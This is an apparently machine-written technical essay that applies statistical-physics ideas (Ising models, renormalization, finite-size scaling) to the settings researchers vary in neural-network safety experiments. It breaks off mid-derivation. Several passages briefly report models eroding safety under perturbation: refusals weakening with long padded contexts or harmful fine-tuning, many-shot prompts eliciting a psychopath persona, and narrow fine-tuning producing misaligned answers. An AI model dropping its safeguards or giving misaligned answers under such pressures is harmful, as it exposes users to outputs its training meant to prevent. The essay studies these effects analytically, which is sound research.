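# Scale variables and control parameters in experiments that perturb neural networks

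## Background: phase transitions, coarse-graining and the knobs of an experiment

Researchers who study the safety of neural networks often vary one setting of a network, such as the length of the prompt or the share of weights they delete, and watch its behaviour. Any such setting is a knob, and the value at which measured behaviour changes markedly is a threshold. Papers often describe thresholds in terms from statistical physics, which derives the behaviour of large bodies from the interactions of their many small parts. Physicists, however, vary two kinds of quantity. A control parameter, such as the temperature of a magnet, changes the system itself. A scale variable sets the resolution or extent at which a physicist describes the system, without changing it.

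Two experiments on language models show why the difference is easy to miss. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) gave a small chat model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, prompts with up to 128 examples of how an unpleasant persona, such as a psychopath, would answer yes-or-no questions about itself. As the number of examples grew, the model's probability of answering a new question in character rose slowly, then steeply around 50%, then levelled off. In *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages*, Nakaishi, Nishikawa and Hukushima (2024) varied the sampling temperature, which controls how random the choice of each next word is. At low temperatures their models kept repeating a phrase about the number of schools in the United States, and at high temperatures they produced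 incomprehensible text. The change came near a temperature of 1.

Bigelow and colleagues use the term "phase boundary", while Nakaishi and colleagues use "phase transition". Whether the two flips are the same kind of change depends on what those terms require, and the simplest way to see that is with a model of a magnet.

### The Ising model and its vocabulary

The Ising model reduces a magnet to a grid of spins, each of which points either up (+1) or down (−1). Kadanoff (2009), in *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories*, writes the probability of any arrangement of spins σ as proportional to

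$$\exp\Big(K\sum_{\text{neighbours}}\sigma_r\sigma_s + h\sum_r \sigma_r\Big).$$

The coupling K sets how strongly neighbouring spins interact. When K is positive, arrangements in which neighbours agree are more probable. The applied field h pushes every spin in the same direction. Both K and h are energies divided by the temperature, so heating the magnet shrinks them together and leaves the spins more nearly independent.

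The average of all the spins, called the magnetization, is the order parameter of this system, the measured quantity that distinguishes one phase from another. For boiling water, the order parameter is the density. Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024) give this example in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* and add that finding a good order parameter for an unfamiliar system takes intuition and prior knowledge. In a safety experiment, the order parameter is whatever the experimenter scores, such as the share of requests that a model refuses, and that score may not be a good choice.

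The magnet responds differently to its two control parameters, temperature and field. Below a critical temperature, it stays magnetized in one of two directions even with no field. If an experimenter holds the temperature there and sweeps the field from slightly negative to slightly positive, the magnetization jumps from one direction to the other, which physicists call a first-order transition. If the experimenter instead leaves the field at zero and raises the temperature, the magnetization shrinks without a jump and reaches zero at the critical point, which is a continuous transition. Not every Ising model has these transitions. Ising found none for spins along a line, while Rudolf Peierls and Robert Griffiths proved that a two-dimensional grid has one.

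Strictly, a phase transition is a change that becomes a discontinuity or singularity as the system grows without limit. Kühn and Rosenow (2026) write in *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages* that a critical point is "not merely a threshold". A crossover, by contrast, stays smooth at any size. In the Ising model, for example, the spins do not interact when K is zero, and the magnetization in a field h is tanh h, an S-shaped curve between −1 and +1 that is the same for any number of spins.

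Arnold and colleagues explicitly use "phase transition" in a broader sense than the strict one, to mean a sudden shift in qualitative behaviour as a control parameter varies. They gave a chat model from the Mistral family the prompt "T is larger than 42. True or False?" and swept the integer T. The distribution of outputs changed abruptly at 42, as expected of a model that can order integers. In another test the whole prompt was a bare integer, and models from the Pythia family showed an abrupt change between 2020 and 2021. The likely cause is the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into units called tokens, which encodes numbers below 2021 as one token and larger ones as two. Both changes fit the broader definition, but neither needs a large collection of interacting parts to explain it.

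Interaction among distant parts is what the correlation length measures: the distance over which the parts of a system still influence one another noticeably. In an early approximate theory that Kadanoff (2011), in *Relating Theories via Renormalization*, recounts, it grows as

$$\xi = a\,\big(T_c/|T-T_c|\big)^{1/2},$$

where a is the spacing of the grid and T<sub>c</sub> the critical temperature. One per cent away from T<sub>c</sub> the correlation length is ten spacings; a hundredth of a per cent away it is a hundred, and at T<sub>c</sub> it is infinite. The exact exponent differs, but the divergence is real and even visible, since a clear fluid turns milky near its critical point as patches of liquid-like and gas-like density grow large enough to scatter light.

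How correlations fade with distance helps to identify a phase. Kühn and Rosenow describe the pattern for the two-dimensional Ising model. A statistical measure of dependence falls off exponentially in the disordered phase, levels off above zero in the ordered phase, and decays as a power law, with no typical distance, at the critical point. But power laws can have other causes. Kühn and Rosenow also obtain them from a hierarchical grammar without tuning any parameter to a critical value.

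### Coarse-graining and the renormalization group

Near a critical point, the correlated regions contain too many spins for a direct calculation. Physicists instead use coarse-graining, which replaces a detailed description with one that has fewer variables but keeps the large-scale behaviour. Kadanoff illustrates the method with a square of 81 spins, which he divides into nine blocks of nine. He replaces each block with a single spin that points the way most of its members do, leaving nine block spins on a grid three times as coarse. He then looks for new couplings between the block spins that keep the free energy, which determines the magnet's bulk properties, exactly the same, so that the new variables and couplings still describe the same magnet.

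In 1971, Kenneth Wilson extended the method by allowing every coupling that the symmetries permit and repeating the coarse-graining many times. The couplings change at each round, and their path is called the renormalization group flow, or RG flow. It usually ends at a fixed point, a set of couplings that further rounds do not change. Above the critical temperature, the blocks eventually outgrow the correlation length, and the couplings between them become weak. Below it, with no field, the couplings grow strong, which is associated with long-range order and the first-order jump. Exactly at the critical temperature, the couplings flow to a fixed point where they are neither zero nor infinite.

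Near that critical fixed point, a round of blocking that enlarges the grid spacing by a factor ℓ multiplies a small deviation from the fixed point by ℓ<sup>y</sup>, where y depends on the kind of deviation. If ℓ = 3, then after five rounds a deviation with y = 1 has grown 243-fold, while one with y = −1 has shrunk to 1/243 of its size. Physicists call deviations that grow *relevant*, those that shrink *irrelevant*, and the rare ones that do neither (y = 0) *marginal*. A small field and a temperature slightly off the critical value are both relevant perturbations, so an experimenter has to tune both field and temperature to reach the critical point. Most microscopic details are irrelevant, which is why certain magnets and boiling fluids behave identically near their critical points even though they have little in common at the level of atoms.

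Raising the temperature moves the magnet to a different starting point, and so onto a different path, while another round of blocking moves the description further along the path it is already on. Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, draw a similar distinction for neural networks. They name context length as one candidate for a scale, and treat single training settings, such as a network's width or learning rate, as control parameters. Their proposal is a research agenda, and they leave open which scales are natural to a network.

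### Five knobs

**Context length** is the amount of text, counted in tokens, that a model processes before it answers. Safety experiments lengthen the context with examples or padding and record how often the model refuses or completes harmful requests. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) padded the tasks of AI agents with up to 200,000 tokens. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%, while Grok 4 Fast's fell from near 80%. Some models' performance on harmless tasks also collapsed, and Hadeliya and colleagues doubt that all the extra refusals were related to safety training.

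**Sampling temperature** acts after the network has done its work. The network assigns a score z to every token it might produce next, and the sampler picks token a with probability

$$p_a = \frac{e^{z_a/T}}{\sum_b e^{z_b/T}}.$$

A low temperature T concentrates the probability on the top-scoring tokens, and a high T spreads it out. At T = 0, by convention, the sampler always takes the top token, which is called greedy decoding. Experimenters vary T to test whether refusals persist. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four models, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share of prompts on which the verdict depended on the seed rose from 5.1% at T = 0 to 23.6% at T = 1, with no sudden jump. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, went up to T = 2 and found that, on average over seven models, 91.9%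 of the refusals made under greedy decoding persisted.

**Fine-tuning steps** are the small updates made to a network's weights when its training continues on new data. Experiments usually track a harmfulness score as the number of steps increases. In *Booster* (2024), the score of a safety-trained Llama 2 model rises with the number of steps on harmful data but barely changes on a harmless dataset, so the effect of a given number of steps depends on the data. Other experiments fine-tune a model on a narrow subject and test it on unrelated questions. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models fine-tuned on medical, financial or sports material gave misaligned answers to such questions in 27% to 35% of trials.

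**Pruning fraction** is the share of a network's weights or connections that is removed, usually to make the network cheaper to run. Experimenters track toxicity or task performance as the fraction rises. Toxicity scores need careful interpretation. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) reports that they drop again under heavy pruning, perhaps only because the text has become flat and incoherent. At 70% or 80% sparsity, a reasoning model in *When Reasoning Meets Compression* (2025) repeated itself until it reached its length limit. In *Phase Transitions in Neural Networks Pruning*, Pesce (2026) retrained the network during pruning and removed up to 98% of connections with little loss of performance. Pesce interprets the eventual collapse as a phase transition with connectivity as the control parameter.

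**Activation steering** adds a fixed vector to a network's internal activations while it runs. If v is the activation at some layer and d is a direction associated with a trait, the experimenter replaces v with v + m·d and varies the strength m. A common way to find d is to average the activations over each of two contrasting sets of prompts, such as harmful and harmless ones, and subtract one average from the other. The outcome is again a rate of behaviour, such as how often the model refuses or how probable the persona's answer becomes. Bigelow and colleagues found that the response to m is S-shaped within a moderate range and that this pattern breaks down beyond it.

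### Infinite systems and finite networks

Strictly speaking, only an infinite system has phase transitions, and all of these networks are finite. Kadanoff (2010), in *Theories of Matter*, explains why using the Ising model. Every bulk property of the model follows from a sum with one exponential for each arrangement of the spins. For 81 spins, the sum has 2<sup>81</sup> terms, about 2.4 × 10<sup>24</sup>. Each term is positive and varies smoothly with K and h, so the sum of any finite number of terms does too, and so does its logarithm, which gives the free energy. A jump or kink can appear only in the limit of infinitely many spins, a result Kadanoff calls the extended singularity theorem. At a meeting in 1937, the question of whether the sum could explain a sharp transition was contentious enough that the chairman put it to a vote.

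The bigger a finite magnet is, the more steeply its magnetization changes with the applied field. For example, if the coupling is so strong that all N spins always point the same way, the magnetization in a field h is tanh(Nh). A single spin then needs a field of about 1.47 to reach nine-tenths of full magnetization, while a thousand spins need about 0.00147. On a coarse graph, the curve for a thousand spins already looks like a jump, and it becomes one as N goes to infinity. If the spins do not interact, the curve does not get steeper as N grows.

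In the philosophy of physics, *Becoming Large, Becoming Infinite* (2021) discusses a set of claims that each look true but are jointly inconsistent: real systems are finite, real systems have phase transitions, and phase transitions occur where the theory has a singularity. The easiest to give up seems to be the claim that transitions in nature are literal singularities. Kadanoff takes a similar view, treating the sharp transition as an extrapolation from the behaviour of large bodies. A bucket of water has so many molecules that no thermometer could detect the rounding of the transition.

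Phase transitions are harder to identify in neural networks because the systems studied are small. The prompts of Bigelow and colleagues held at most 128 examples, and Nakaishi and colleagues analysed sequences of about a thousand words. At these sizes, a phase transition and a crossover can produce the same curve. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to repeat the measurement at several sizes and see whether the change keeps getting sharper as size increases, a method called finite-size scaling. But it is not obvious what counts as the size of a language model. Nakaishi and colleagues use the length of the generated text, while *Phase Transitions in Large Language Models and the O(N) Model* (2025) compares models with different numbers of parameters and reports the same transition temperature in all of them.

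Under the strict definition, the two flips look different. Nakaishi and colleagues varied both temperature and text length. Below T ≈ 1, their summed correlation kept growing in proportion to the length of the text, and above it the sum levelled off. This is the right kind of evidence for a phase transition. However, Kühn and Rosenow applied the same temperature rule to an artificial grammar with exactly known probabilities and saw no transition at the sizes they could reach. They regard the question as open for real language models. Bigelow and colleagues varied the number of examples, and a smooth S-shaped function of that number fits their data closely. They did not increase a separate system size to see whether the curve sharpens. Neither paper draws this contrast, which follows from the definitions. The number of examples could also be either the size of the system or a push applied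 to it, and we can't tell which from the shape of the curve.

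## How a scale variable differs from a control parameter

Distinguishing a scale variable, such as system size, from a control parameter, such as perturbation strength, requires criteria that can be applied before looking at the measured curves. These criteria are easiest to find in a one-dimensional chain of spins, where coarse-graining takes one line of algebra.

### Three marks of a change of scale

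Take the Ising model on a long line with no applied field, and let t = tanh K, where K is the coupling. The average product of two neighbouring spins is then t, and the average product of two spins r places apart is t<sup>r</sup>. To coarse-grain the line, drop every second spin. Summing over a dropped spin s with neighbours s<sub>1</sub> and s<sub>2</sub> gives

$$\sum_{s=\pm1} e^{K s_1 s + K s s_2} = A\,e^{K' s_1 s_2}, \qquad \tanh K' = \tanh^2 K,$$

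where A is a constant. The spins that remain form another Ising line, with t<sup>2</sup> in place of t. By the same argument, keeping every b-th spin gives t<sup>b</sup>.

Two such steps compose into one. If t = 0.9, keeping every second spin gives 0.81, and keeping every third of the survivors gives 0.81<sup>3</sup>, or about 0.53. Keeping every sixth spin of the original line gives 0.9<sup>6</sup>, which is the same number. If R<sub>b</sub> stands for the step that keeps every b-th spin, the rule is

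$$R_{b_2}R_{b_1} = R_{b_1 b_2}.$$

Some recipes obey it only loosely. Applied twice, in blocks of nine, Kadanoff's majority rule can make the final block spin point up when only 25 of the 81 original spins do, if five of the nine blocks contain five up-spins each. Applying the rule once to all 81 spins would make the final spin point down.

Each step also loses information. Erbin, Lahoche and Ousmane Samary (2021) point out in *Non-perturbative renormalization for the neural network-QFT correspondence* that this makes the renormalization group only a semi-group, meaning that its steps combine but have no inverse. For example, a line whose bonds alternate between t = 0.9 and t = 0.4 becomes a uniform line with t = 0.36 after one step, and so does a uniform line with t = 0.6, so the original line can't be identified from the coarse one alone. The loss can be quantified with the Kullback–Leibler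 divergence, which measures how easily two probability distributions can be told apart from samples. For 13 spins in a row, the divergence between a line with t = 0.9 and one with t = 0.8 is 0.20. It falls to 0.17 if one keeps every second spin, and to 0.08 if one keeps every sixth.

Removing every second spin is a change of description because the change in coupling offsets the change in spacing. Losing information is not enough to make it one, since smashing the magnet loses information too. On the original line, two spins 12 places apart have an average product of 0.9<sup>12</sup>, about 0.28. After the removal, the same two spins are six places apart, and their average product is 0.81<sup>6</sup>, again about 0.28.

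Physicists usually write this in continuous form. Let μ be the resolution, here the number of spins per unit length, and let g be a coupling. The beta function

$$\beta(g) = \frac{\partial g}{\partial \ln \mu}$$

gives the change in the coupling that keeps predictions fixed as the resolution changes. For the line, with t as the coupling, β(t) = −t ln t. It vanishes at t = 0, where the spins are independent, and at t = 1, where they all agree, so these are the fixed points. Two spins a distance x apart have correlation C = t<sup>μx</sup>, and it satisfies

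$$\Big(\frac{\partial}{\partial \ln\mu} + \beta(t)\frac{\partial}{\partial t}\Big)\,C = 0.$$

Changing μ alone would change C by μx ln t · C, and changing t alone would change it by the opposite amount. This is the simplest case of the Callan–Symanzik equation, which Curtis Callan and Kurt Symanzik found independently in 1970. The general equation has another term because many coarse-graining schemes also rescale the variables.

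### What a control parameter does instead

Heating the line lowers t but does not change the spacing. If t falls from 0.9 to 0.81, the correlation between spins 12 places apart falls from 0.28 to 0.08. Nothing offsets this drop, so measuring the magnet before and after heating would reveal it.

A control parameter normally also moves a system onto a different flow trajectory. For example, switching on a field puts the line on a path it could not otherwise reach, because coarse-graining never creates a field where there was none. But with no field, the line has only one coupling, and every value of t between 0 and 1 lies on a single path. Heating the line until t falls from 0.9 to 0.81 gives the same value as one round of coarse-graining. Heating and coarse-graining then follow the same trajectory, but they differ in their effect on the correlation at a fixed distance. The fixed observable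 is therefore the safer test. The same exception occurs in a simple neural network.

The extent of a description is a scale variable when a physicist looks at only a small patch of a large two-dimensional magnet, because this leaves the magnet unchanged. If the physicist cuts the patch out, extent is no longer a scale variable, because the patch's edge spins lose neighbours and the patch becomes a different, smaller magnet.

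### Observer's resolution

Some settings don't change the network but also have none of the structure above. Suppose the harm score of a model's answers rises linearly from 0 to 100 over 1,000 fine-tuning steps. A grader who reports only whether the score exceeds 50 will see no change for 500 steps and then a jump. If the grader raises the threshold to 80, the jump moves to step 800. The threshold is an example of observer's resolution, the fineness of a measuring tool or metric. The number of test prompts is another, since 20 prompts can't show a change in refusal rate smaller than five percentage points.

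An observer's resolution, like a scale variable, can be changed without changing the system. But a scale variable comes with a theory at each setting, and the couplings change from one setting to the next so that the theories agree about large-scale behaviour. An observer's resolution, such as a pass mark, comes with no such theory. The same quantity can belong to either class, depending on what the researcher does with it. Rounding a network's inputs to fewer decimal places only makes the measurement coarser, unless someone also works out how the couplings must change with the rounding. Erbin and colleagues do that calculation for a simple network.

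These definitions suggest a step-by-step way to classify a knob, although no source sets it out in this form. The first step is to state what the system is, which is what most disagreements in the literature are about. If turning the knob changes how that system behaves at a fixed level of detail, the knob is a control parameter. If the system stays the same, the knob is a scale variable when it has a rule that composes, loses information and offsets the lost detail with new couplings. Otherwise, it sets the observer's resolution.

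### Implicit and explicit renormalization

Greenspan and colleagues apply this framework to neural networks to improve interpretability, the study of what goes on inside them. They distinguish implicit renormalization, the coarse-graining a network does itself during training and use, from explicit renormalization, which an analyst does afterwards with a tool.

As an example of the implicit kind, they describe language models that track slowly varying facts, such as the topic or the speaker, over long stretches of text, and grammar and individual words over short ones. They do not expect there to be a single correct scheme. Their candidate scales include context length, depth (the layer at which one reads the network), and the noise level in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in stages. They also propose ordering the eigenmodes of a kernel, a function that measures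 how similarly a network treats two inputs. The eigenmodes are patterns of variation across the inputs, each with an eigenvalue that gives its weight.

The kernel proposal has the worked calculation closest to the magnet's. Greenspan and colleagues review *Wilsonian Renormalization of Neural Network Gaussian Processes* (2025), in which Jessica Howard, Ro Jefferson and colleagues study a form of regression that very wide networks approach. Whether the regression can learn a mode depends on how the mode's eigenvalue compares with the ratio of the assumed noise variance to the number of data points. With a noise variance of 1 and 1,000 data points, that ratio is 0.001, and a mode with eigenvalue 0.00001 has almost no effect on learning. Howard and colleagues remove such modes in thin slices, starting with the smallest eigenvalues, and adjust the noise parameter at each step to compensate. They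 stop at the first learnable mode. The adjusted theory predicts how error falls with more data on many real datasets. The eigenvalue cutoff has the features of a scale variable, including a compensating change in a coupling, which here is the noise parameter.

The main explicit example is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train to rewrite the first network's activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. Clustering neurons, pruning them, or keeping only the top k eigenmodes would also qualify. In each case the analyst chooses how fine the description is.

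Every scheme needs a cutoff, the finest detail it keeps. A network with a given architecture, dataset and training procedure can resolve only so much of the structure in the data. Greenspan and colleagues call this limit an implicit cutoff, and they take gaps in the kernel's eigenvalues and directions in which activations barely vary as signs of where it lies. An explicit cutoff comes from the analysis tool, for instance from the size of an autoencoder's dictionary. In their view, a good explicit cutoff should match the implicit one. If it is finer than anything the network has learned, the analyst will be interpreting noise.

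Coarse-graining also requires a notion of locality. The block-spin method groups nearby spins, and in a magnet it is obvious which spins are nearby. In a network, "nearby" could mean that two tokens are adjacent or that a kernel scores two things as similar. A scheme that uses the wrong definition could produce a coarse description in which everything interacts with everything.

### Testing the list of control parameters

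Greenspan and colleagues say that width, learning rate, dataset size, initialization variance (the spread of a network's random weights before training) and autoencoder dimension are "better thought of as control parameters" than as directions for coarse-graining. This is one of the few explicit classifications in the literature.

Width and learning rate fit the definition of a control parameter well, because changing the width gives a different network and changing the learning rate generally gives a different trained network. Greenspan and colleagues complicate this slightly by also describing an "inter-model" renormalization in a space of settings that includes width and depth. In that picture, networks with different settings fall into a few broad regimes, including one where training amounts to linear regression on fixed features. Because this renormalization compares different networks,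 under the definitions used here it describes the effects of control parameters.

Dataset size is harder to classify. In an appendix, Greenspan and colleagues describe *Bayesian Renormalization* (2023), in which David Berman, Marc Klinger and Alexander Stapleton treat the amount of data as the scale. For example, an observer knows a fair coin's probability of heads to within about 0.05 after 100 tosses and to within about 0.005 after 10,000, though the coin has not changed. Updating on 100 tosses and then on 200 more is the same as updating on 300, so the steps compose. Coarse-graining a magnet removes information, so it corresponds to discarding data rather than adding it.

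Both classifications can be right because they concern different systems. If the system is the source of the data, dataset size is a scale variable, because it sets the resolution at which an observer knows the source. If the system is the trained network, as in most safety experiments, dataset size is a control parameter, because more data produces different weights. Dataset size may still determine where an implicit cutoff falls in the network. Francesco Cagnetta and Matthieu Wyart found this for an artificial grammar in a 2024 paper on how deep networks learn the structure of language. According to Greenspan and colleagues, a finite training set limits the distance over which a network can learn correlations between tokens.

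Classifying autoencoder dimension as a control parameter looks like a mistake, or at least loose wording. Earlier in the same paper, Greenspan and colleagues give it as an example of a "tunable scale". A small dictionary might contain one feature for scientists, and a larger one separate features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. They add that the true scale is probably more complicated than one setting. Enlarging the dictionary doesn't change the network under study, so its size is a control parameter of the autoencoder rather than of that network, which may be what they meant.

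Whether the dimension is a scale variable depends on how the dictionaries are related. Researchers normally train each autoencoder separately, and Greenspan and colleagues note that different training runs can yield different features from the same network. There may therefore be no fixed rule for reducing a large dictionary to a small one, so the steps between sizes do not compose, and the dimension is best classed as observer's resolution. The dimension is closer to a scale variable in Matryoshka autoencoders, which train nested dictionaries of increasing size together. Their narrow dictionaries learn coarse features and the wider ones add detail, but nobody has yet supplied the equivalent of a beta function for them.

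Depth, which is missing from the list, can be either a scale variable or a control parameter. Reading the tenth layer of a network instead of the fifth changes the description, while building a network with ten layers instead of five changes the system. Greenspan and colleagues mention depth in both roles, as a candidate scale and as a setting that distinguishes one model from another.

### The dispute over weight variance

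Published calculations seem to contradict each other only on initialization variance. Erbin and colleagues report that changing the spread of the weights is a renormalization flow. In *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021), Daniel Roberts, Sho Yaida and Boris Hanin use the same quantity to separate two phases, as one would use temperature.

Erbin and colleagues study untrained networks with a single hidden layer of N units. They draw the weights at random with a spread set by σ<sub>W</sub>, and treat the resulting random functions with the methods of quantum field theory, the branch of physics in which much of renormalization grew up. For a particular exponential activation function, and leaving out a constant from the biases, the average product of a network's outputs at inputs x and y is

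$$K_W(x,y) = \sigma_W^2\,\exp\Big(-\frac{\sigma_W^2\,|x-y|^2}{2d_{\rm in}}\Big),$$

where d<sub>in</sub> is the number of input dimensions. Outputs therefore stay correlated up to a distance of order √d<sub>in</sub>/σ<sub>W</sub> between inputs. At infinite width this formula describes the statistics completely. At finite width there are corrections, which Erbin and colleagues represent with couplings. The most important coupling, u<sub>4</sub>, shrinks roughly as 1/N.

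They then define two renormalization groups. In the passive one, the analyst coarsens the grid on which the inputs lie and leaves the network unchanged. In the active one, the analyst keeps the grid fixed and changes σ<sub>W</sub>, which they acknowledge changes the network. They compare the active version to turning a thermostat's knob to bring a ferromagnet towards its critical temperature. By their own analogy, then, σ<sub>W</sub> acts as a control parameter for the network.

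They call it a flow because, for a given N, networks with different values of σ<sub>W</sub> lie on one trajectory, so the couplings at one value can be used to predict those at any other. Their equations give a power law in σ<sub>W</sub> for u<sub>4</sub>, with an exponent of magnitude 4 − d<sub>in</sub>, which is 3 for one-dimensional inputs. In simulations at ten widths from 2 to 1,000 units, the fitted exponents ranged in magnitude from 2.92 to 3.04. In *Renormalization in the neural network-quantum field theory correspondence*, Erbin, Lahoche and Ousmane Samary (2022) repeated the measurement at four widths with ensembles of 30,000 networks and found magnitudes between 2.96 and 3.09. The agreement holds even for networks with two hidden units, where an approximation that assumes large N would not be expected to work.

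The result is so clean because σ<sub>W</sub> enters this network's hidden layer only through the product σ<sub>W</sub>x, and then multiplies the output once more. Apart from the output bias, a network drawn with spread σ<sub>W</sub> therefore has the same statistics as σ<sub>W</sub>f<sub>1</sub>(σ<sub>W</sub>x), where f<sub>1</sub> is a network drawn with spread 1. Doubling the spread is equivalent to doubling both the inputs and the resulting output. Erbin and colleagues do not make this argument, but it follows from their definitions. It makes their network the counterpart of the Ising line with no field, where there is only one path and the control parameter happens to move the system along it.

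One can still tell the two apart with the fixed observable. With one-dimensional inputs a distance 1 apart, the correlation between outputs is 0.61 at σ<sub>W</sub> = 1 and 0.14 at σ<sub>W</sub> = 2. By Erbin and colleagues' own formula, the networks along the active flow have the same output only if one also rescales the inputs and outputs, although they describe the output as the same. The active flow also loses nothing, since one can turn σ<sub>W</sub> back down. By the criteria above, σ<sub>W</sub> is a control parameter, and the precision of the inputs in the passive version is the scale variable.

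*The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* covers networks of many layers, with depth as the scale variable. Roberts, Yaida and Hanin average over the signals in earlier layers to describe the current one, and follow how the interactions between neurons change from layer to layer. They call this "representation group flow", a pun on "RG flow", the physicists' abbreviation for renormalization group flow. The spread of the weights and biases sets the starting rule for the flow.

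What that rule does is easiest to see from two different inputs. *Deep Information Propagation* covers the same ground, and in that 2016 paper the correlation between the signals from two inputs approaches a fixed value exponentially, over a characteristic number of layers ξ<sub>c</sub>. In the ordered phase the fixed value is 1, so that deep layers can't tell the inputs apart, and

$$\xi_c = -\frac{1}{\ln \chi_1},$$

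where χ<sub>1</sub> is the factor by which a small shortfall from perfect correlation shrinks in one layer. If χ<sub>1</sub> = 0.9 then ξ<sub>c</sub> is about 9.5 layers, and if χ<sub>1</sub> = 0.99 it is about 100. In the chaotic phase, nearby inputs separate instead. For networks with tanh activations, the *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023) explain that large biases favour order, because every input receives the same push, and large weights favour chaos. On the critical line between the phases χ<sub>1</sub> = 1, ξ<sub>c</sub> is infinite, and the approach to the fixed value follows a power law. Networks that start near this line can be deeper and still train, which is why *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?* (2021) recommends tuning the initial weights and biases to it.

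*Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (2026) also treats weight and bias spread as the control parameters and depth as the scale variable. It adds a third phase, with no biases and small weights, in which the signal itself dies away with depth, and it obtains all three phases by taking depth to infinity.

The formula for ξ<sub>c</sub> is the same as the one for the Ising line's correlation length, with layers in place of spins and χ<sub>1</sub> in place of t. It also shows why weight variance gives a threshold here. At χ<sub>1</sub> = 0.9, a small difference between two inputs keeps about 35% of its size after 10 layers and 0.003% after 100. The change from merged to distinct inputs as the weight variance crosses the critical line is therefore sharper in deeper networks, just as a magnet's transition is sharper in larger systems. Erbin and colleagues' network has no such threshold,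 because it has one hidden layer and a pure power law has no special point.

The two results therefore don't conflict, although the word "flow" makes them sound opposed. One concerns how finely an observer resolves the inputs to a shallow network, and the other concerns how signals change as they pass through a deep one. In both cases weight variance is a control parameter, as Greenspan and colleagues classify it. All of these calculations are for untrained random networks, so they don't show that a trained language model has either a single trajectory or a critical line.

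### Whether networks have a natural scale

Calling a setting of a language model a scale variable assumes that the model has a scale to vary. Greenspan and colleagues acknowledge that this is uncertain. They write that finding natural scales is largely empirical, that critical points may not exist in networks or may exist only in restricted regimes, and that a single natural scale, "if it exists", is probably a combination of several that researchers can already track. They also see a problem with rescaling. A magnet has a unit of length, which physicists stretch after each round of blocking, but everything in a network is dimensionless, and no one knows what principles would replace this stretching.

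An earlier roadmap for the agenda drew sharper objections online. One sceptical reader doubted that renormalization suits architectures designed to mix information from many scales, such as full attention, where every token can draw directly on every earlier one, however distant. Defenders of the agenda replied that long-range interactions change the type of renormalization without ruling it out, and that much depends on how one measures distance. Physicists do renormalize magnets with long-range forces, which partly supports the reply, but those forces weaken with distance according to a known law, and nothing in the design of full attention guarantees that. The same reader also expected large networks to go through a great many transitions, and many important changes to involve no transition.

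Another reader asked which way the flow runs. The roadmap described training as a flow from coarse to fine, because the network acquires detail, but the reader thought that a network which turns an image into a label must go from fine to coarse. The answer was that training can run from coarse to fine and inference from fine to coarse, and that inference might also count as refinement if later layers pick up more abstract distinctions. A scale variable loses information in one direction, so if researchers can't agree on the direction, they have not yet defined the variable.

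The idea is also hard to test. Greenspan and colleagues propose to discard the supposedly fine detail and see whether the behaviour of interest survives. They note that a failure could come from a wrong choice of scale, a badly placed cutoff, a poor measure of relevance, or a feature that shrinks under coarse-graining but still matters. One failed test is therefore weak evidence that no natural scale exists. They plan to begin with artificial data whose hierarchy, and therefore right scale, is known in advance.

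## What thresholds mean in Ising models

Like the artificial data that Greenspan and colleagues plan to use, Ising models have a known scale, which is the spacing between spins. Some also have exact solutions. We can use these models to compare a threshold in a control parameter with one in a scale variable. This section starts with the chain of spins because it has no threshold in temperature.

### A chain with no threshold

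Removing every second spin from a chain with no applied field, a step that physicists call decimation, leaves a chain whose coupling K′ satisfies tanh K′ = tanh² K, as the previous section showed. Singh and Singh (2024), in *Real Space Renormalization Group for One-Dimensional Ising Chains*, also write the rule as

$$K' = \tfrac12 \ln\cosh 2K .$$

Keeping only every b-th spin gives

$$\tanh K' = (\tanh K)^b .$$

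Writing the average product of two spins r places apart, (tanh K)<sup>r</sup>, as e<sup>−r/ξ</sup> gives the correlation length

$$\xi = -\frac{1}{\ln\tanh K}.$$

At K = 1 the correlation length is 3.67 spacings, and at K = 2, half the temperature, it is 27.3. The colder chain's correlation curve is therefore the warmer chain's curve stretched by a factor of about 7.4. Spins 10 places apart at K = 1 have an average product of about 0.066, and so do spins about 74 places apart at K = 2.

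In the chain, correlations alone do not distinguish a control parameter from a scale variable. If the distance axis has no units, a reader can't tell whether the second curve comes from a colder magnet or from the same magnet measured in smaller units of distance. The fixed-distance test in the previous section separates heating from coarse-graining only because the experimenter knows the spacing independently.

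Cooling the chain also never produces a transition. Under repeated decimation, a coupling of K = 2 falls to 1.65, 1.31, 0.96 and 0.63, and continues towards zero. The only fixed points are K = 0 and K = ∞. Singh and Singh point out that a transition needs a fixed point from which small deviations in K grow, but here each step multiplies them by tanh 2K, which is always less than 1. They find the same two fixed points when strong and weak bonds alternate along the chain and when the bonds follow a Fibonacci pattern. *Interplay Between Approximation Theory and Renormalization Group* (2021) puts the chain's critical point at exactly zero temperature.

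A short chain can still look magnetized. For large K the correlation length is close to ½e<sup>2K</sup>, which is about 11,000 spacings at K = 5, so all the spins in a chain of 1,000 will usually point the same way. A long enough chain at the same temperature has no magnetization.

### A grid where the flows part

On a two-dimensional grid, removing spins creates new couplings between the remaining spins, including diagonal ones, and every further step creates more. Alexander Migdal and Leo Kadanoff avoided this with an approximation. According to *Real Space Renormalization Group Techniques and Applications*, the approximation became popular because Kadanoff interpreted it in 1976 as moving bonds.

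Ueda (2024), in *Renormalization group flow and fixed-point in tensor network representations*, derives the rule for a square grid. The aim is to keep every second spin in each direction. Of every four spins, one stays, two sit halfway along the new bonds, and one sits in the middle of a new square. The approximation takes the bonds that touch the middle spin and lays them on top of the parallel bonds along the new grid lines. The middle spin then interacts with nothing, and the bonds along the lines have strength 2K. What remains between two surviving spins is a three-spin chain, which the decimation rule handles exactly. Replacing K with 2K gives

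$$K' = \tfrac12 \ln\cosh 4K .$$

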